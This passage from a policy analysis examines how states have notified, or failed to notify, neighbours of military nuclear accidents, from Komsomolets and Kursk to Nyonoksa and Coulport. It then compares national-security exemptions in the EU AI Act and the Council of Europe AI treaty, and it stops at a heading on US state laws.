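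Eleven weeks after the loss of Komsomolets, the Norwegian rescue centre at Bodø learned that another Soviet nuclear submarine was drifting about 65 miles off the coast and giving off smoke. The centre sent a telex to Murmansk offering help and received a refusal 80 minutes later, Time reported. A pipe had burst in the cooling system of one reactor. Moscow said no radioactivity had escaped, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Weather key to N-sub’s safe return*.

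This case was a better test of Article 1 than Komsomolets because the fault was in the reactor itself. If Soviet officers thought, even for an hour or two, that the core might overheat, they should have warned Norway before Norway asked. Outsiders do not know whether they did think so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Aboard Sub?*, the crew of a Norwegian vessel saw smoke coming from a third Soviet nuclear submarine in July, and a Soviet official told Norwegian radio that it was part of an exercise.

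### The Kursk and K-159

On the morning of 12 August 2000, two explosions sank the Kursk, a submarine with two nuclear reactors, in the Barents Sea about 250 kilometres from Norway. All 118 men aboard died. Seismic stations in Norway and elsewhere, British and American submarines, and a Norwegian military research ship detected the explosions, but Norway's radiation protection authority did not learn of the sinking from any of these detections.

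Amundsen and colleagues, who worked for the authority, describe how it learned of the accident. At 09:50 on 14 August the rescue centre at Bodø passed on rumours of an accident. At 13:10 the authority reported the rumours to the IAEA and the other Nordic countries. At about 16:30, some 55 hours after the explosions, it received a fax from the Norwegian embassy in Moscow. Russian officials there had confirmed the accident and said that the reactors were shut down and the submarine carried no nuclear weapons.

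The IAEA thus heard of the Kursk accident from Norway before Russia had confirmed it to Norway. When the Norwegians asked the agency and the Nordic governments what they knew, none could add anything, according to Statens strålevern's bulletin *Beredskapen ved havariet av den russisk reaktordrevne ubåten Kursk i Barentshavet* (2001).

Russia did not immediately know what had happened. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Kursk Accident*, the navy said a rescue ship found the wreck early on 13 August, but a deputy prime minister said officials identified it only at 6:30 that evening. Even if the later time is correct, about a day passed before Norway had confirmation.

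Divers and instruments found no leak from the reactors, then or during a second expedition that autumn. The Norwegian authority wrote in its bulletin that the sinking was not a nuclear accident. That makes it hard to accuse Russia of breaking the convention or the pledge, since the most exposed neighbour did not think either applied.

The authority also calculated a worst case, in which an accident while raising the wreck released all the radioactive material. According to *K-159* (Hermansen, Selnæs and colleagues, 2006), individual fish might then contain up to 100 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram, and the average in the Barents Sea would be 10 to 20, compared with less than 1 at the time. Norway's limit for food was 600. A fishing nation could still call such a rise significant, because buyers might refuse the fish and the convention sets no numerical threshold for significance.

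The K-159, an old submarine, sank on 30 August 2003 while under tow to a scrapyard, less than 130 kilometres from the Norwegian border. Nine men died. It had about 800 kilograms of spent fuel in its reactors but carried no nuclear weapons. The Norwegian authority learned of the sinking about five hours later from a radio report based on Russian media. A Russian diplomat briefed the foreign ministry in Oslo the same day, but Russia did not warn the authority directly.

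A 1993 notification agreement between Norway and Russia covered only accidents that might spread significant radioactivity to the other country. Hermansen and colleagues concluded that it did not necessarily apply to K-159. Less than two months later, the authority and Russia's atomic energy ministry signed a protocol of intent that lowered the threshold, with accidents like this one in mind. Both sides evidently saw that a government could follow the rules without telling its neighbour about a sunken reactor, leaving it to learn from the news.

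### Plants and fuel stores on land

On 6 April 1993 a tank exploded at a reprocessing plant in Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia whose main industrial complex made plutonium for weapons. According to Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental organisation, the resulting cloud contaminated about 200 square kilometres, and the accident rated four on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events. An IAEA study found contamination up to 28 kilometres from the site.

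The nearest foreign border was several hundred kilometres away. On the wide reading, Article 1 lists the plant, but an accident that affected only one part of Siberia does not meet the border condition, so notice was voluntary under Article 3.

Russia was much more open than the Soviet Union had been about earlier accidents at such plants. In an interview with the newspaper *Izvestiya*, translated by the US government service JPRS (1993), the director of the combine said that local radio had carried the news within an hour. The newspaper wrote that this might be the first time since 1949 that officials had disclosed such an explosion almost immediately.

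The details were less reliable. Finland had asked whether the tank held plutonium, the most important question for health. Two days after the explosion, Russia's atomic energy ministry wrongly told Finland's radiation safety centre that it had held uranium and not plutonium. The Russian president's adviser on ecology, Aleksei Yablokov, said the same day that it had held both, and Bellona later listed plutonium among its contents.

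It is unclear how the IAEA first heard of the accident. According to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1993* (1994), the agency used its emergency system to collect details and pass them to member states and the media. Three of its experts left for Siberia less than 24 hours after being invited to review the situation. Russia cooperated well, but this does not establish that it sent a notice under the convention.

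In 1989 containers of spent submarine fuel at Andreyev Bay, on the Kola Peninsula about 50 kilometres from the Norwegian border, began to leak highly radioactive water into a fjord. According to an *Izvestiya* article in the JPRS collection, Norway learned of the leak only in 1993, when Bellona published material from the Northern Fleet's archives. The head of Norway's radiation protection authority accused the Soviet Union of violating its agreements to warn its neighbours.

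On the wide reading, Article 1 covers stores of spent naval fuel, so this leak may have breached the convention as well as a pledge. That depends on how far the water travelled and how radioactive it still was when it reached the open sea. A state that hides an accident of this kind also hides the evidence of whether it had a duty to report it. In 1989, nobody outside the fleet could take these measurements because they didn't know about the leak.

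Releases from civil sites may also go unreported. In the autumn of 2017 instruments across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission, and no state reported a release. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the most likely source was the Mayak complex, which once made plutonium for Soviet bombs and now reprocesses mostly civil fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The concentrations in Europe were harmless, but a civil reprocessing plant falls under Article 1 on either reading. If the scientists are right, Russia was no more open about a release from a listed civil activity than about accidents on its submarines.

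### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Russia's defence ministry announced an explosion the same day, according to Krzyzaniak (2019) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hromadske's *Leave. No, Stay* recounts that official bodies then contradicted each other until late on 9 August, when Rosatom confirmed that the accident was nuclear.

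On 10 August the organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests said that four of its stations had detected an event at the time and place of the blast, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). On 13 August the Russian weather service reported that gamma radiation in nearby Severodvinsk had briefly risen to between four and sixteen times its usual level, according to DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019).

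Russia explained its position to the IAEA only after the agency contacted it. In a reply quoted in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), the Ministry of Emergency Situations said that the convention did not apply because the site "does not belong to the facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy", and that radiation in the region had returned to its natural level.

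The first reason is the narrow reading of Article 1, stated by the government that owned the site. It is the clearest known example of a nuclear-armed state using that reading to explain why it gave no notice. A court would have to count it as evidence of how Russia understands the convention, but probably would not give it much weight. One ministry wrote the reply after an embarrassing accident, and Soviet experts had not objected in 1986 when colleagues described military reactors as covered.

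Russia's second reason was stronger. If the release never threatened another state, Article 2 did not apply on either reading, and Russia did not need to invoke the site's military purpose. The rise in radiation at Severodvinsk was brief, and the city is more than 400 kilometres from Finland. In the following days, Norwegian scientists found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine in the air near the Russian border, but could not link it to the explosion.

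Even the wide reading might not have covered the device, because Rosatom spoke of "isotopic power sources" and Article 1 lists radioisotopes only for certain civil purposes and for power in space. The United States, however, concluded that the device was a nuclear-powered cruise missile. An American official said in October that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering it from the seabed (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*). The engine of such a missile contains a reactor, which Article 1 would include.

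If the device was outside Article 1, the old Soviet pledge still applied to any danger of a release across the border. The reply that Webb quoted mentioned neither the pledge nor Article 3. Russia may have judged correctly that no neighbour was at risk, but other governments had little means of checking. Finnegan (2019) reported in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* that several Russian stations in the test-monitoring network had stopped sending data, two on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Russian officials told the monitoring organisation that there were communication problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

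Russia has continued to develop the missile. On 26 October 2025 its chief of the general staff announced that one had flown 14,000 kilometres five days earlier. Norway confirmed the launch from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and its radiation authority measured nothing unusual. A flight that goes as planned is not an accident, so neither the convention nor the pledge required notice. A crash might have required it, and neighbours would have depended on Russia to tell them where the reactor had come down.

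### A weapon test and the other four states

On 2 August 1987, gas from a Soviet underground nuclear test broke through to the surface on Novaya Zemlya, and laboratories in Scandinavia later found traces of fission products in the air. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone there. Even so, this accident best fits the terms of a pledge, because the convention's list does not include weapon tests, the gas crossed a border, and the Soviet expert at the 1986 talks had expressly included nuclear explosions in his promise.

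No Soviet warning has come to light. The Soviet government had a strong reason to stay silent. The 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests to underground sites also forbids tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, so notifying Sweden or Norway would have come close to admitting a violation.

The other four nuclear-weapon states have had accidents too, but none is known to have put another country at serious risk:

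- **United States:** In August 2008 the US Navy told Japan that the submarine Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive cooling water, possibly for two years and during visits to Japanese ports. The total was minute. Japan had the news directly from the Americans, though long after the leak began.
- **Britain and France:** In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. France first said that its submarine had probably hit a container. The two governments acknowledged the collision ten days later, after a British newspaper had revealed it, and said that there had been no danger from the reactors or weapons.
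- **China:** American officials said in September 2024 that a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan that spring. They did not know whether it had fuel on board, and China has not confirmed the accident. Wuhan is so far inland that even a leak would probably not have required notice.

Britain also provides the best recent example of a small accident at a weapons site whose details stayed secret for years. In 2019 a burst pipe flooded part of Coulport, the Scottish depot that stores the warheads for Britain's submarines. Water containing low levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, ran into Loch Long. The public learned the details in August 2025, after journalists spent six years seeking the files under freedom of information law. Scotland's environmental regulator judged that the water posed no risk to health. Britain did not break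 its pledge to report accidents, because the pledge covered only those that might affect other states.

### How many pledges the record tests

The table lists the main cases. The fourth column uses the wide reading of Article 1 for accidents that involved a reactor, fuel or waste.

| Accident | Measured release | Risk to another state | Rule that applied | Official notice abroad | Did outsiders know first? |
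|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-219, 1986 | None reported at the time | Very unlikely | Pledge at most; convention not yet in force | United States and IAEA, within about a day | Unclear |
| Novaya Zemlya test, 1987 | Traces in Scandinavia | Crossed a border, but harmless there | Article 3 and pledge | None known | Yes |
| Komsomolets, 1989 | Small leaks found later | Very unlikely | Article 3 | IAEA and three Western states, within a day | Yes |
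| Submarine off Norway, June 1989 | None, according to Moscow | Possible if the reactor overheated | Article 1 if a release was likely | Reply to Norway after 80 minutes | Yes |
| Andreyev Bay, 1989 | Radioactive water in a fjord, amount unclear | Unclear | Article 1 if it might reach Norway | None to Norway | No, they learned in 1993 |
| Tomsk-7, 1993 | Contamination up to 28 km away | Very unlikely | Article 3 | Finland had details after two days; IAEA notice unclear | No, local radio reported it |
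| Kursk, 2000 | None | Unlikely | Article 3 at most | Norway after about 55 hours | Yes |
| K-159, 2003 | None | Unlikely | Article 3 at most | Norway's foreign ministry, the same day | Norway heard through Russian media |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | 4 to 16 times normal gamma levels in Severodvinsk | Unlikely, but hard to check | Disputed | IAEA, after it asked | Foreign sensors recorded the blast |
| Coulport, 2019 | Low levels of tritium | None | Article 3 | None known | No, the public learned in 2025 |

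Only the 1987 weapon test clearly fell under a pledge to notify, and the Soviet Union apparently broke that pledge. A looser count could include K-219, Komsomolets and Nyonoksa, because a government might reasonably have feared in the first hours that a release would cross a border. The Soviet Union gave notice of the two submarine accidents without being asked, but Russia did not do so after Nyonoksa. If Nyonoksa's device was outside Article 1, the looser count gives four cases, with the pledge honoured in two of them.

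Four cases are too few to estimate a rate of compliance, and they all concern one of the five states. No known accident has required the other four, Britain, China, France and the United States, to keep their pledges, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that they would.

Hidden accidents also distort the count. The Andreyev Bay leak became public because an environmental group obtained naval records, which the Soviet Union's collapse had made easier to get. China has not opened its archives comparably. The table is therefore more likely to include accidents that a government reports, or that happen in view of a foreign navy, than fires and leaks inside a closed base. The true record is probably worse than the table shows, though nobody can tell by how much.

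The two Soviet notices are also weak evidence that the pledge changed behaviour. Both came while Gorbachev was trying to repair the damage done by secrecy over Chernobyl, and the minutes on K-219 record his reasons. The same government said nothing publicly about Andreyev Bay. It warned others when openness brought diplomatic credit or when Western forces were likely to find out anyway.

No known accident since 1986 has spread plutonium from a warhead into another country. India and others most wanted the convention to cover this kind of accident, and it remains unclear whether the five nuclear-weapon states would report one.

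## Whether a state can give notice without revealing military secrets

A state could usually warn its neighbours of a military nuclear accident without revealing much that would help a rival. People downwind need to know roughly where the release is, when it will reach them and what it contains, but not the name of a submarine or the design of its reactor. The hardest case is a weapon burning on a road or in a crashed aircraft, because almost any useful warning would suggest that a weapon was there. Even so, several pairs of rivals have promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

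### What Article 5 asks for

The first notice under the convention is short, so most of the sensitive information would come in the fuller report that must follow. Article 5 lists eight headings for that report, but the text in the United Nations Treaty Series limits what a state must disclose under them. The state must provide only the data "then available", so it doesn't have to finish an investigation first. Under Article 2(b), the information must also be relevant to minimising the radiological consequences in the affected states. A navy would have to report that a reactor had lost its cooling if this affected the likely release, but not which pump failed or who made it.

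Article 5 refers to data available to the notifying state, and that state holds its navy's measurements, so a government could only weakly argue that secret data are not "available". The relevance test protects secrets better, because much of what a navy most wants to hide would not help anyone downwind.

Article 5(3) lets other governments use the information without restriction unless the notifying state provides it "in confidence". This exception covers the fuller report but not the first notice, which the IAEA must pass to every party. It also limits how governments use the information but doesn't clearly limit who receives it. Article 4(b) requires the IAEA to give the fuller report to any party or member state that asks, with no exception for confidential material. A notifying state could argue that the agency must keep such material confidential, but a careful navy would assume that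 its rivals would read whatever it sent to the agency.

### An invented submarine accident

Suppose that at 02:10 a fire disables the cooling system of a submarine's reactor. The submarine is on the surface in its own country's waters, 40 kilometres from a town in the neighbouring country. Its officers expect the fuel to start melting and releasing radioactivity at about 05:00. The wind is blowing towards the town at 5 metres per second, so the radioactivity would reach it at about 07:15.

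The table fills in the eight headings with as little military detail as the neighbour could safely accept. All the figures are invented.

| Article 5 heading | What the notice could say | Do neighbours need it? | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature | Reactor accident at 02:10, within 5 km of a named headland; release likely from 05:00 | Yes, at once | A nuclear-powered vessel is in trouble there |
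| Facility or activity | A ship's reactor | Yes, but only the general type | Little more, if the notice omits the class and name |
| Cause and likely development | Cooling lost; fuel damage expected | The development, yes; the cause, only in outline | A design weakness, if the cause is specific |
| Character of the release | Mainly iodine and caesium, with at most 1,000 trillion becquerels of iodine-131, near sea level | Yes, as an upper limit | The fuel's type and history, if the mixture is exact |
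| Weather and water | Wind towards the town at 5 metres per second | Useful, though they have their own forecasts | Nothing |
| Monitoring results | Radiation levels at three points on the coast | Yes, as soon as they exist | A rough check on the size of the release |
| Protective measures | People within 10 km told to stay indoors | Useful for comparison | How serious the government thinks the accident is |
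| Behaviour over time | Heaviest release before 09:00, then a decline | Yes | When the crew hopes to regain control |

With this information, the neighbour can keep people indoors, stop fishing boats from leaving and hand out iodine tablets. The tablets protect the thyroid best if people take them before the radioactive iodine arrives or within about two hours afterwards. A notice at 03:00 would leave more than four hours for these measures, while a report at noon would come too late for the tablets, even if it were perfect.

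The neighbour loses little by knowing only the rough location. At a distance of 40 kilometres, an error of 5 kilometres changes the expected direction of the plume by about seven degrees, much less than the uncertainty in an early wind forecast. If the town were only 6 kilometres away, the same error could send rescuers to the wrong streets, so the navy would have to give a more precise location.

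The radioactive release contains more sensitive information. The proportions of caesium isotopes help to show how long the navy's fuel has been in use, and uranium particles can show how highly enriched it is. In the first hours, however, doctors and farmers need only upper limits on the amounts of the main radioactive substances. The state may not be able to keep the fuel details secret anyway, because foreign laboratories can analyse particles that land on their own territory.

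The notice would still reveal something of military value. Britain and France each have four submarines armed with nuclear missiles and normally keep at least one at sea. If that submarine lost the use of its reactor, a rival would badly want to know. Describing the vessel only as a ship would hide whether it carried missiles, but the rival could use the named headland to work out where to look. But a burning submarine on the surface is hard to hide from satellites and patrol aircraft, and one that stays deep in the ocean is much less likely to contaminate a town. Rivals can therefore often detect for themselves the accidents that neighbours most need to hear about.

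### When a weapon is burning

If the fire in this example reached a warhead, the notifying state would also have to warn of plutonium. The neighbour's health officials would need different instruments and advice, because ordinary radiation monitors can easily miss plutonium and iodine tablets do not protect against it.

If a government warned of plutonium from a fire aboard a submarine, the warning would not prove that a weapon was burning, because used reactor fuel also contains plutonium. A military lorry or a bomber has no reactor to explain the plutonium, so a similar warning after a crash would reveal that it was carrying nuclear weapons.

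The government could begin with a vaguer message, such as "radioactive smoke; keep people indoors and do not rely on iodine tablets". That would protect people for the first hour or two, but the neighbour would soon need to know about the plutonium to decide which fields to close and whom to test. The neighbour would not need to know the weapon's type or the mass and shape of its parts. But the notice would unavoidably reveal that a weapon was at that place, which is the secret that the American policy of neither confirming nor denying protects.

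A duty that covered every source would slightly reduce this problem. A report of plutonium from a military depot could then concern a weapon, a fuel shipment or a waste store, and the government would not have to say which in order to show that the duty applied. But this ambiguity would conceal little at a depot already widely suspected of storing warheads.

### Agreements between rivals about nuclear weapons

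In a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union, its main adversary, the United States accepted a duty to report some incidents with its nuclear weapons. It resisted such a duty in Vienna fifteen years later. The 1971 agreement grew out of talks on limiting nuclear arms, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

France wanted to join the US-Soviet accident agreement. In *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*, Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, told the American ambassador in Paris that the Soviets had tried to draft a text other states could join. He said the Americans had resisted because they suspected an attempt to isolate China. His explanation concerns diplomacy, not the danger of disclosing secrets. France instead made its own agreement with the Soviet Union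 through letters of 16 July 1976, according to *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), and Britain followed in October 1977.

| Agreement | What a state must report | Recipient and channel | Duration | Known use after a weapon accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war | Each other, mainly by the Washington–Moscow hotline | Unlimited | Possibly K-219 in 1986 |
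| France and Soviet Union, 1976 | An accident or unexplained incident that could lead to the explosion of one of their nuclear weapons | Each other, by the Paris–Moscow hotline | In force in 1982, by a British minister's account | None known |
| Britain and Soviet Union, 1977 | Much the same | Each other, by the London–Moscow hotline | Still in force in 1987 | None known |
| India and Pakistan, 2007 | A nuclear weapon accident that could cause harmful fallout or a risk of nuclear war | Each other, by the hotlines between foreign secretaries and between heads of military operations | Five years, renewable by agreement; last announced term ended in 2022 | None known |

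It is unclear whether the 1971 agreement prompted Moscow's warning about K-219, the submarine that sank in the Atlantic. The lack of other known cases does not mean that the channels failed. The defence minister Peter Blaker told the British Parliament that the American, British and French arrangements with Moscow were "regularly tested" (Hansard, 1982). Leaders have also used the American hotline for other purposes, first during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 and again in 2016, when President Obama warned Russia against interfering in the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

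The three agreements with Moscow show that governments will disclose the most secret facts about their weapons when they think silence is more dangerous, but they provide less support for a duty to report contamination. The American and Soviet governments had to report a possible nuclear explosion, but not a fire that only scattered plutonium, so neither Palomares nor Thule would clearly have qualified. Each notice would also have gone to one government over a private line. A defender of the 1986 exception could fairly say that such a warning is very different from telling more than a hundred governments about a leaking weapon.

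The agreement between India and Pakistan answers much of that objection. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, as given by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires notice of accidents that may cause "an international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance", or that have security implications for the other country. The first condition repeats the test in Article 1 of the convention almost word for word and applies it to warheads. Two hostile neighbours thus accepted between themselves a rule that the United States had refused to accept for all states.

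India and Pakistan also addressed secrecy more clearly than the convention does. Neither may pass the other's information to a third country without consent, unless it concerns the environment, public health or safety. If Pakistan learned that plutonium from an Indian warhead was drifting towards a third country, it could warn that country, but it could not freely publish what India had said about the weapon.

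The agreement gives much less detail about what a notice must contain. It requires "relevant information" if the accident is likely to affect the other side. Mishra and Ahmed (2014) concluded in *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* that the two countries needed a joint procedure for deciding what information was relevant. The researchers, one Indian and one Pakistani, found no public information about how the governments were carrying out the agreement. By contrast, the two countries' 2005 agreement on missile tests includes a standard form for notices (Stimson Center, *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing*). A form for weapon accidents would let each government decide in advance which details it could disclose.

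It is unclear whether the 2007 agreement on weapon accidents is still in force. The missile-test agreement renews itself every five years unless one side objects, but the 2007 agreement is extended only if both sides agree each time. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the term had ended the day before Pakistan announced India's consent in 2017, although Pakistan had proposed the extension weeks earlier. The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) gives the new term as 2017 to 2022.

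No announcement of a further extension has come to light. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) still listed the agreement as existing, but did not say that the governments had renewed it. They do keep other military agreements in force when relations are bad. In September 2026, after a collision between two warships, India accused Pakistan of breaching a 1991 agreement, according to the Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). An unannounced renewal is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

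Britain and the Soviet Union tried another way to give warning without revealing secrets. Their treaty of 10 April 1990, the *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1990), published by the FCDO, the British foreign ministry, covers accidents under both Article 1 and Article 3 of the convention. Each state "shall forthwith notify" the other of an Article 1 accident. For an Article 3 accident, which could involve a weapon, they "are prepared to notify each other as soon as possible" if the state where it happened thinks it could matter for radiological safety in the other.

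"Are prepared to" is weaker than "shall" and resembles the Soviet pledge of 1986. But here the two foreign ministers, who had clear authority to bind their states, put the promise in a treaty and named the recipient. They also agreed to exchange plant drawings, cooling diagrams and emergency plans, but only for civil power stations. One state could therefore warn the other of a military accident without giving it any right to learn how the damaged equipment worked.

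### India's missile launch in March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan's Punjab province. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's armed forces announced the intrusion the next evening, and India publicly admitted the launch on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. India later dismissed three air force officers.

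According to the Stimson Center, India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to tell Pakistan about the launch. The centre called this a missed opportunity to ease tensions. The two governments had set up the line to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but the centre knew of no crisis in which they had used it.

India may not have broken any rule. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, not accidental launches of cruise missiles. The 2007 agreement covers only accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and it may have lapsed about two weeks before the launch. Pakistan had a better argument under the Lahore memorandum of 1999, because a missile flying unannounced from one nuclear-armed country into another could arguably create a risk of nuclear war. India could answer that an unarmed missile in peacetime created no such risk.

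Secrecy does not explain India's silence well. Pakistani radar had tracked the missile and Pakistani officers had the wreckage, so a call saying the launch was a mistake would have revealed very little. Embarrassment is a likelier reason, though Indian officials may also have spent the first hours finding out what had happened. The case is a reason not to assume that a government is protecting secrets whenever it keeps quiet about a military accident.

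It also shows that a hotline does little good unless someone has orders to use it. The heads of military operations used their own line to arrange the ceasefire that ended four days of fighting in May 2025, but both governments wanted to talk then. After an embarrassing accident, only one side knows what happened, and it may not want to tell the other.

### How health and aviation rules protect armed forces

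Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state that assesses that an event on its territory may become an international health emergency must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The regulations have no general exclusion for armed forces. The United States attached a statement of its interpretation when it accepted them in December 2006.

According to that statement, the duty applies whatever the source of the danger, including natural, accidental or deliberate releases of "radionuclear materials". Its wording covers plutonium from an American warhead that burns in the United States, if the smoke could cause a health emergency abroad. The American government had described, in a health treaty, a duty much like the one it had rejected for the nuclear convention twenty years earlier. It may not have been thinking of its own weapons, and a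 single warhead fire would rarely create that risk.

The United States protected its armed forces in a separate paragraph about Article 9, which requires states to report, "as far as practicable", health risks they discover outside their territory. The American government said a notice would not be practicable if it undermined the ability of American forces to operate effectively in pursuit of national security. Iran objected to this.

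The American wording is narrower than a military exemption in one important way, because it depends on the harm a particular notice would do, not on who caused the danger. An outbreak at an American base in Texas gets no special treatment. But the United States alone would decide whether a notice harmed its operations, and it could then stay completely silent, since the paragraph does not mention a shorter or later report. The wording would also apply to accidents abroad like those at Palomares and Thule.

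The International Health Regulations handle confidentiality better than the nuclear convention does. The WHO generally keeps a notice from wider circulation while it checks the facts. It may release the information under certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread or a declared emergency. A state can therefore report early without immediately telling every rival, and it knows in advance what would end the confidentiality.

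Aviation law has a simpler exception. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil flying, does not apply to state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. Its rules on investigating accidents and notifying other countries connected to the aircraft therefore do not cover a crash involving only a fighter jet, and the air force can investigate it in secret.

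This exclusion causes less trouble than a similar one would for radioactivity. Under the same treaty, a military aircraft needs permission to fly over another country, so the host government can set conditions or refuse, but it cannot keep out a radioactive plume. The exclusion also has less effect when civilians are involved. In January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner remained within the civil system despite the army's involvement, and the civilian National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and published details of the helicopter's flight and equipment.

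A cross-border release resembles that collision more than a lone fighter crash, because people outside the armed forces are already in danger. Aviation practice therefore supports keeping an accident secret when it affects only the military, but gives little support for doing so once it affects civilians.

### How much silence secrecy can justify

In peacetime, the need to protect military secrets is a good reason to say nothing about an accident that poses no foreseeable danger abroad. When a dangerous release may reach another country, that need can justify giving only a rough location and a general description of the source, explaining the cause later, and sending technical details only to the governments that need them. Limiting who receives the details would require a clearer confidentiality rule in the convention, because the IAEA must currently share the fuller report on request.

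Confirming that a damaged weapon was in a particular place harms a government less than it might seem, because the government can move its other weapons and guard the site. A more awkward problem is that outsiders could also learn something from its silence after a later crash, but only if they already knew of the crash and thought that any plutonium would have crossed a border. Such cases would be rare, so preventing these inferences is a weak reason to leave a town unwarned.

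A state has a much stronger case for silence in wartime. A notice that a missile submarine is drifting off a named headland could bring an attack within the hour that kills the crew and makes the release worse. The navy could still warn a neutral neighbour privately that radioactive smoke was coming, without naming the source. But it would have to trust the neighbour not to tell the enemy, and some navies would reasonably refuse to take that risk. Neither the convention nor the 1986 pledges contain a separate rule for war, although war gives a government its best reason to break a duty to notify.

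## National-security exemptions in current AI incident-reporting rules

Current AI incident laws require companies to report to regulators. Most expressly exempt defence or intelligence work, whereas the 1986 convention excludes nuclear weapons only by not listing them. Outside the European Union, no rule written for AI requires one government to warn another about a particular incident. No government is known to have pledged to report accidents with its military AI. In two prominent cases in 2026, other countries depended on what an American company or the US government chose to tell them.

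### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

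Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how grave the harm must be. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives firmer deadlines, including two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for most other serious harm.

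Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. They must report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Hardly anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter,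 so its starting date of August 2026 appears not to have changed. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems.

Article 2(3) of the Act limits both duties by exempting AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. It also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

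This exemption depends on the system's purpose. A private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is exempt, but an army that uses AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs probably isn't. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption further. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the rules, and a military system becomes subject to them if someone later uses it for policing or humanitarian work.

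The exemption also has a gap, because Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and Article 55 to AI models, the underlying programs on which companies build systems. If a defence ministry builds a planning tool on a commercial model and the tool shuts down part of a power grid, the ministry does not have to report it, but the model's developer might, because Article 2(3) does not mention models and this one is also sold to the public. The developer could respond that a serious incident is defined as the malfunction of an AI system, and that this system is outside the Act.

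The developer has the stronger argument on the definition, but the Act's purpose supports the AI Office, since the same fault could appear in a civilian product the next day. Even if the AI Office won, the developer could report only what the ministry had told it. The EU's founding treaties also let member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests.

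### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities comply with international law. The article excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

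Both exemptions depend on what the activity is for or about, regardless of who carries it out. "Related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively", so a government could invoke it for a border-control system that officials use mainly for immigration and occasionally to look for spies.

The exemptions matter little for incident reporting, because the treaty does not require anyone to report incidents. It requires parties to manage the risks of AI and, under Article 25, to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could satisfy that article by submitting a general paper to the next meeting of the parties, months after an accident.

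### California, New York and Illinois

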